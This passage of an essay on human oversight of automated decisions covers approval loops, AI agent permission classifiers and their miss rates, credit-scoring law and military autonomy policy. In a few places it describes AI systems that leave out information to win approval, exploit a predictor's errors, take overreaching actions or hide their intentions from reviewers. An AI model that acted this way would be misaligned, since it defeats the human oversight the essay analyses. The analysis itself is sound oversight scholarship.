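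A system might also influence the person's answer, because it supplies the context the person sees. If it gains from approval, it may learn to leave out whatever would lead to a refusal. Christiano replies that every form of oversight depends on the system cooperating, and that a predictor adds only one more thing that can fail. His solution is to make sure the system has no incentive to cut people out, which he admits the loop doesn't do by itself. He adds that when oversight takes little effort, people can examine detailed plans they would otherwise never see. His comparison with ordinary approval is fair, since an agent can write a misleading summary there too, but he understates how much depends on the predictor. A system that searches for actions with high predicted approval will tend to find the predictor's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did.

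Christiano's later grant summary, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), names two problems to solve: harm from wrong predictions, and how people can oversee work too complex for them to understand unaided. More time helps with the second only up to a point, since a clerk who doesn't understand a financial contract after ten seconds may not understand it after a week.

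### How predictable people's permissions are

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested how well a language model could predict whether people would let AI agents have data such as their bank details or the music they listened to. The researchers collected 7,563 decisions from 181 people. The model saw some of each person's decisions, along with what similar people had chosen, and predicted the rest.

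The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for always answering "allow". The model would have allowed about 350 of the 2,319 requests that people had refused (15.2 per cent). Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent on the quarter of requests where the model was most confident, but people would still have had to decide the other three quarters.

Accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent for the most predictable fifth of users and 69.7 per cent for the least predictable fifth. One person generally shared data for travel and health but refused for finance and shopping, and the model predicted that person's answers correctly only 49 per cent of the time. People also disagreed most about sensitive data such as account passwords, so other users' choices are least helpful for predicting the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. The overall figure probably overstates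 the model's accuracy, because the researchers counted only answers of "always" or "never" and left out less definite ones. They were also predicting survey answers, which may differ from what the same people would say after thinking for an hour.

### Automated approval in coding agents

The AI companies' own automated reviewers work differently. Anthropic introduced one as a preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to all users in July. By late November it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to the product's documentation (*permission modes*).

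Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do actions allowed by the user's narrow rules. Most edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse them. A separate model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions, including most shell commands and changes outside the folder. The program suspends very broad "allow" rules in this mode so they don't bypass the classifier.

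The classifier's fast first stage blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flagged. Anthropic reported these error rates when it described the design.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
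| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage can only clear actions, it reduces needless blocks but increases misses. In 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts needless blocks from 850 to 40. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

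The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 cases, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In the earlier invoice example, such a check would prevent £83 of expected loss per invoice and cause about 40p in needless blocks if it missed 17 per cent of wrong payments and blocked 0.4 per cent of good ones. About 0.17 per cent of the payments it allowed would be wrong. Even the reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors is worth paying for only when at least 0.26 per cent of payments are wrong, so it would not be worth paying someone to review the allowed payments. The software's error rates come from programming, so a company would have to measure its own before relying on this.

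When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If the check returns no verdict, the program denies the action by default. The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when the software condenses a long conversation, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

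Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about what an action would affect, and added a category of actions that it should never approve. The company Apollo Research attacked the system, reported what got through, and tested it again after the changes. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. The attacks were invented, so the 7 per cent can't be compared with the 17 per cent on real actions, or with the results of the test against 1,053 people.

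OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

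The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of invented overreaching actions. It also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of actions that users had approved, but this is weak evidence of safety if those users weren't reading the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### How a classifier differs from a predicted person

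Both companies' reviewers estimate whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Christiano's loop estimates what a particular person would say after careful thought. The two approaches often give the same answer, but they learn different things from people.

| | Automated approval in Claude Code | Counterfactual loop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for a decision | Written rules and the user's instructions | The answer a person would give after long thought |
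| When a person is consulted | After repeated blocks, or when a rule requires it | At random, whatever the system predicts |
| What the person's answer does | Decides whether the action goes ahead | Improves and tests later predictions |

A company can read and change written rules, whereas a prediction of what a person would decide may be hard to explain to a customer. Written rules also don't require a large record of careful decisions, which few companies have.

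A weakness of automated approval is that it consults users about actions the classifier blocks but not about those it allows. Users can correct a needless block, but a wrongly allowed action may go unnoticed until the damage appears. Systems that learn when to defer to a person have a similar weakness if nobody checks the cases they decide themselves.

A company could use Christiano's random consultation without adopting the rest of his proposal. If its agents take 100,000 actions a day that the classifier allows, picking one in 5,000 gives a reviewer 20 to examine the next morning. The reviewer would have time to open the files and ask the user what they wanted, without delaying any work. The sample should include a larger share of irreversible actions, because 20 actions picked purely at random would almost all be harmless commands.

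## Checking the design against law and military policy

A shop can let software approve a £94 refund, but a bank refusing a loan or an army firing a missile has less freedom, because some laws and policies require a human role. These rules differ in what the person must do, and a signature doesn't always satisfy them.

### A loan refused in forty seconds

Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her €8,000. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 41 out of 100, and the bank's system recommends refusing anyone below 50. A clerk sees the score, the recommendation and two buttons, and confirms the refusal after 40 seconds. The score is low because the agency's records show an old loan as unpaid, although she repaid it two years ago. The clerk can't see that record, and the applicant doesn't know it exists.

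The clerk formally made the decision, but the outcome was nearly certain once the agency had calculated the score and the bank had set its cutoff at 50. Suppose clerks confirmed 996 of the last 1,000 recommended refusals. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, since the scores may usually be right. But if 3 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations rested on a wrong record, 30 applicants deserved a second look, and clerks refused at least 26 of them anyway.

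### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

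A company can therefore comply by having a person decide before the refusal or, where an exception applies, by letting software decide and offering a human review afterwards. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that the person in the first design needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. They added that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The loan clerk probably fails this test, because a score and a recommendation are not all the relevant data.

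In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how its scoring worked, but withheld the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

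The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain it would fall on the bank, which didn't have the information to explain the score, instead of on the agency that did.

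On this reasoning, the clerk in the example gets involved after the legally important decision. The agency can still issue credit scores, but it needs one of the three exceptions and the safeguards that go with it. The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank whose clerks depart from the recommendation four times in 1,000 would struggle to argue that the score is one factor among many. It would have a much better case if they did so 300 times, for reasons in the applicants' files. If the bank calculates the score itself, the main question is again whether its clerk's involvement is meaningful.

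The same court ruled in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system actually used their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. Such an explanation could have helped the loan applicant discover the wrong record, but she would have had to ask for it after the refusal.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

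Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

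A design with the person on the loop can comply with the Act without a person approving every output, as long as the oversight suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control.

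For the loan, the provider would have to show the clerk enough to interpret the score, and the bank would have to let the clerk set it aside. How well the clerk has to do is less clear, because Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A bank might point to an override button and a training course on automation bias as evidence of compliance, but the word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to ask for more. The bank will have a better answer if it has also tested its clerks with planted errors.

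The July amendment postponed these duties along with the Act's logging duties, because it covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For credit assessment, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products, it is now 2 August 2028. The bank can't wait for these dates, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

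### Human judgment over the use of force

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

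The human judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides to activate a weapon against a certain kind of target, in a certain area and for a limited time. To satisfy the directive, the weapon must keep to those limits, and must stop or prompt the operator for more input if it can't. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching it on and off. The department must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a ship or base from incoming missiles.

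In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. There is a good argument for this flexibility, since a ship's crew may have too little time to approve each interception, and the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet shows that having the final decision doesn't guarantee good judgment. But the standard is hard to violate because it sets no minimum. A commander who activates a weapon for ten minutes over open sea and one who activates it for a week over a city could both claim to have exercised judgment, and the directive alone doesn't define how much judgment is enough. Because the directive is department policy, the department can also change it without a vote in Congress.

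### What the US and China said in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's account on the Chinese government's website, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own remark, not a joint commitment, and the passage doesn't mention weapons.

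The claim of a military agreement comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's written account includes no such agreement, only Xi's general remark about human control.

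In the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. A system built to the broader version would give a person a part in every decision, perhaps including each target, while one built to the narrower version could let a general approve an operation in the morning and leave software to choose the targets all day. Neither version defines "involved", and neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

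An earlier agreement was narrower but identified more clearly which decision people must keep. In November 2024, a written White House statement said that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Reuters reported in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary echoed the point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The wording doesn't cover the warning systems that would inform the people making that decision.

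The United States and China also define "autonomous" differently. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can shut off once they are running. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working stop button would be autonomous under the American directive but not under the Chinese definition. A promise by both countries to avoid autonomous weapons would therefore rule out different weapons for each.

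### Do these rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks many rules requiring human oversight do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials remain free to overrule the machine, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All three rely on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues from earlier experiments that people mostly can't.

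He then argues that the rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend a biased or inaccurate algorithm can adopt it by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score whose workings the defendant couldn't examine, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The judge's discretion helped to justify using the score.

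Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence. His survey covers only what policies require, so it can't show how often oversight rules led agencies to adopt bad systems. But his argument about legitimacy is persuasive in the loan case. If the bank had been forced to admit that software refused people on its own, its managers would probably have asked harder questions about the records behind the score.

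In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, the operator can end up with the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators believed it was shut and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them.

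Elish's few cases can't show how common this is, and some mistakes are the operator's own fault. Her account is still a useful warning about the rules above, because naming an overseer is easier than giving that person control. If the loan applicant complains, the bank's log will show that the clerk refused the loan, but not who decided to hide the credit record from the clerk.

### Replies to the critics

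One reply is that most of these failures come from poor design. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green and share many of his doubts, but they conclude that companies should build systems that support the reviewer, who must be able to "independently see into the loop". The bank could have a clerk make the human decision before an application is refused. Applicants who score between 35 and 49 would first receive the agency's record and have a week to correct it. The clerk would then read the record, the payslips and any reply, and write down a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. At 20 minutes each, 200 such applications a month would take about 67 hours, less than half of one clerk's time. The applicant with the repaid loan would have had two chances to get the error noticed.

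Green could accept this design if the bank proved that it worked, so the disagreement is partly about who has to prove what, and when. It seems right that the organisation should have to prove its design works before it starts refusing people. A reviewer also needn't be the only protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, alongside limits on what an agent can access and the ability to interrupt it.

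Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides reducing errors. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), distinguish several roles for the person, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable. On this view, the bank may owe a refused applicant a conversation with someone who listens and explains, even if that person changes no more outcomes than better software would.

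This is a good argument for keeping some human decisions, but not for keeping the loan clerk's 40-second review. A clerk who never hears from the applicant does nothing for the applicant's dignity, and it isn't fair to hold a clerk accountable for the result if they can't see the record or safely say no. An organisation that keeps human reviewers for the sake of dignity or accountability should therefore give them at least as much time and authority as they would need to catch errors.

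### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should first ask at which step the outcome became practically certain, and whether a person decided anything before then. The auditor can then put the questions below to both the reviewers and their managers, who may answer differently.

| Subject | Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the outcome without a supervisor's permission? | Written limits, and recent cases where a reviewer used them |
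| Authority | Who chose the cutoff, and who can change it? | A named person and the reasons recorded at the time |
| Information | Can the reviewer see the facts behind the recommendation, or only the recommendation? | The actual screen, with a real case open |
| Information | Can the person affected correct those facts before the decision takes effect? | Notices sent to applicants, and corrections that changed a result |
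| Time | How long does a proper review take, and how long do reviewers have on a busy day? | A timed review of sample cases, compared with the workload |
| Time | What happens if nobody answers? | The default action, and a test in which the reviewer stays silent |
| Power to refuse | Does the process stop when the reviewer says no? | A trial refusal, followed through to the final system |
| Power to refuse | What happens to a reviewer who refuses often? | Targets, bonus rules and appraisals |
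| Power to refuse | How often do reviewers refuse when they should? | Results from planted errors, including harmless cases that look suspicious |
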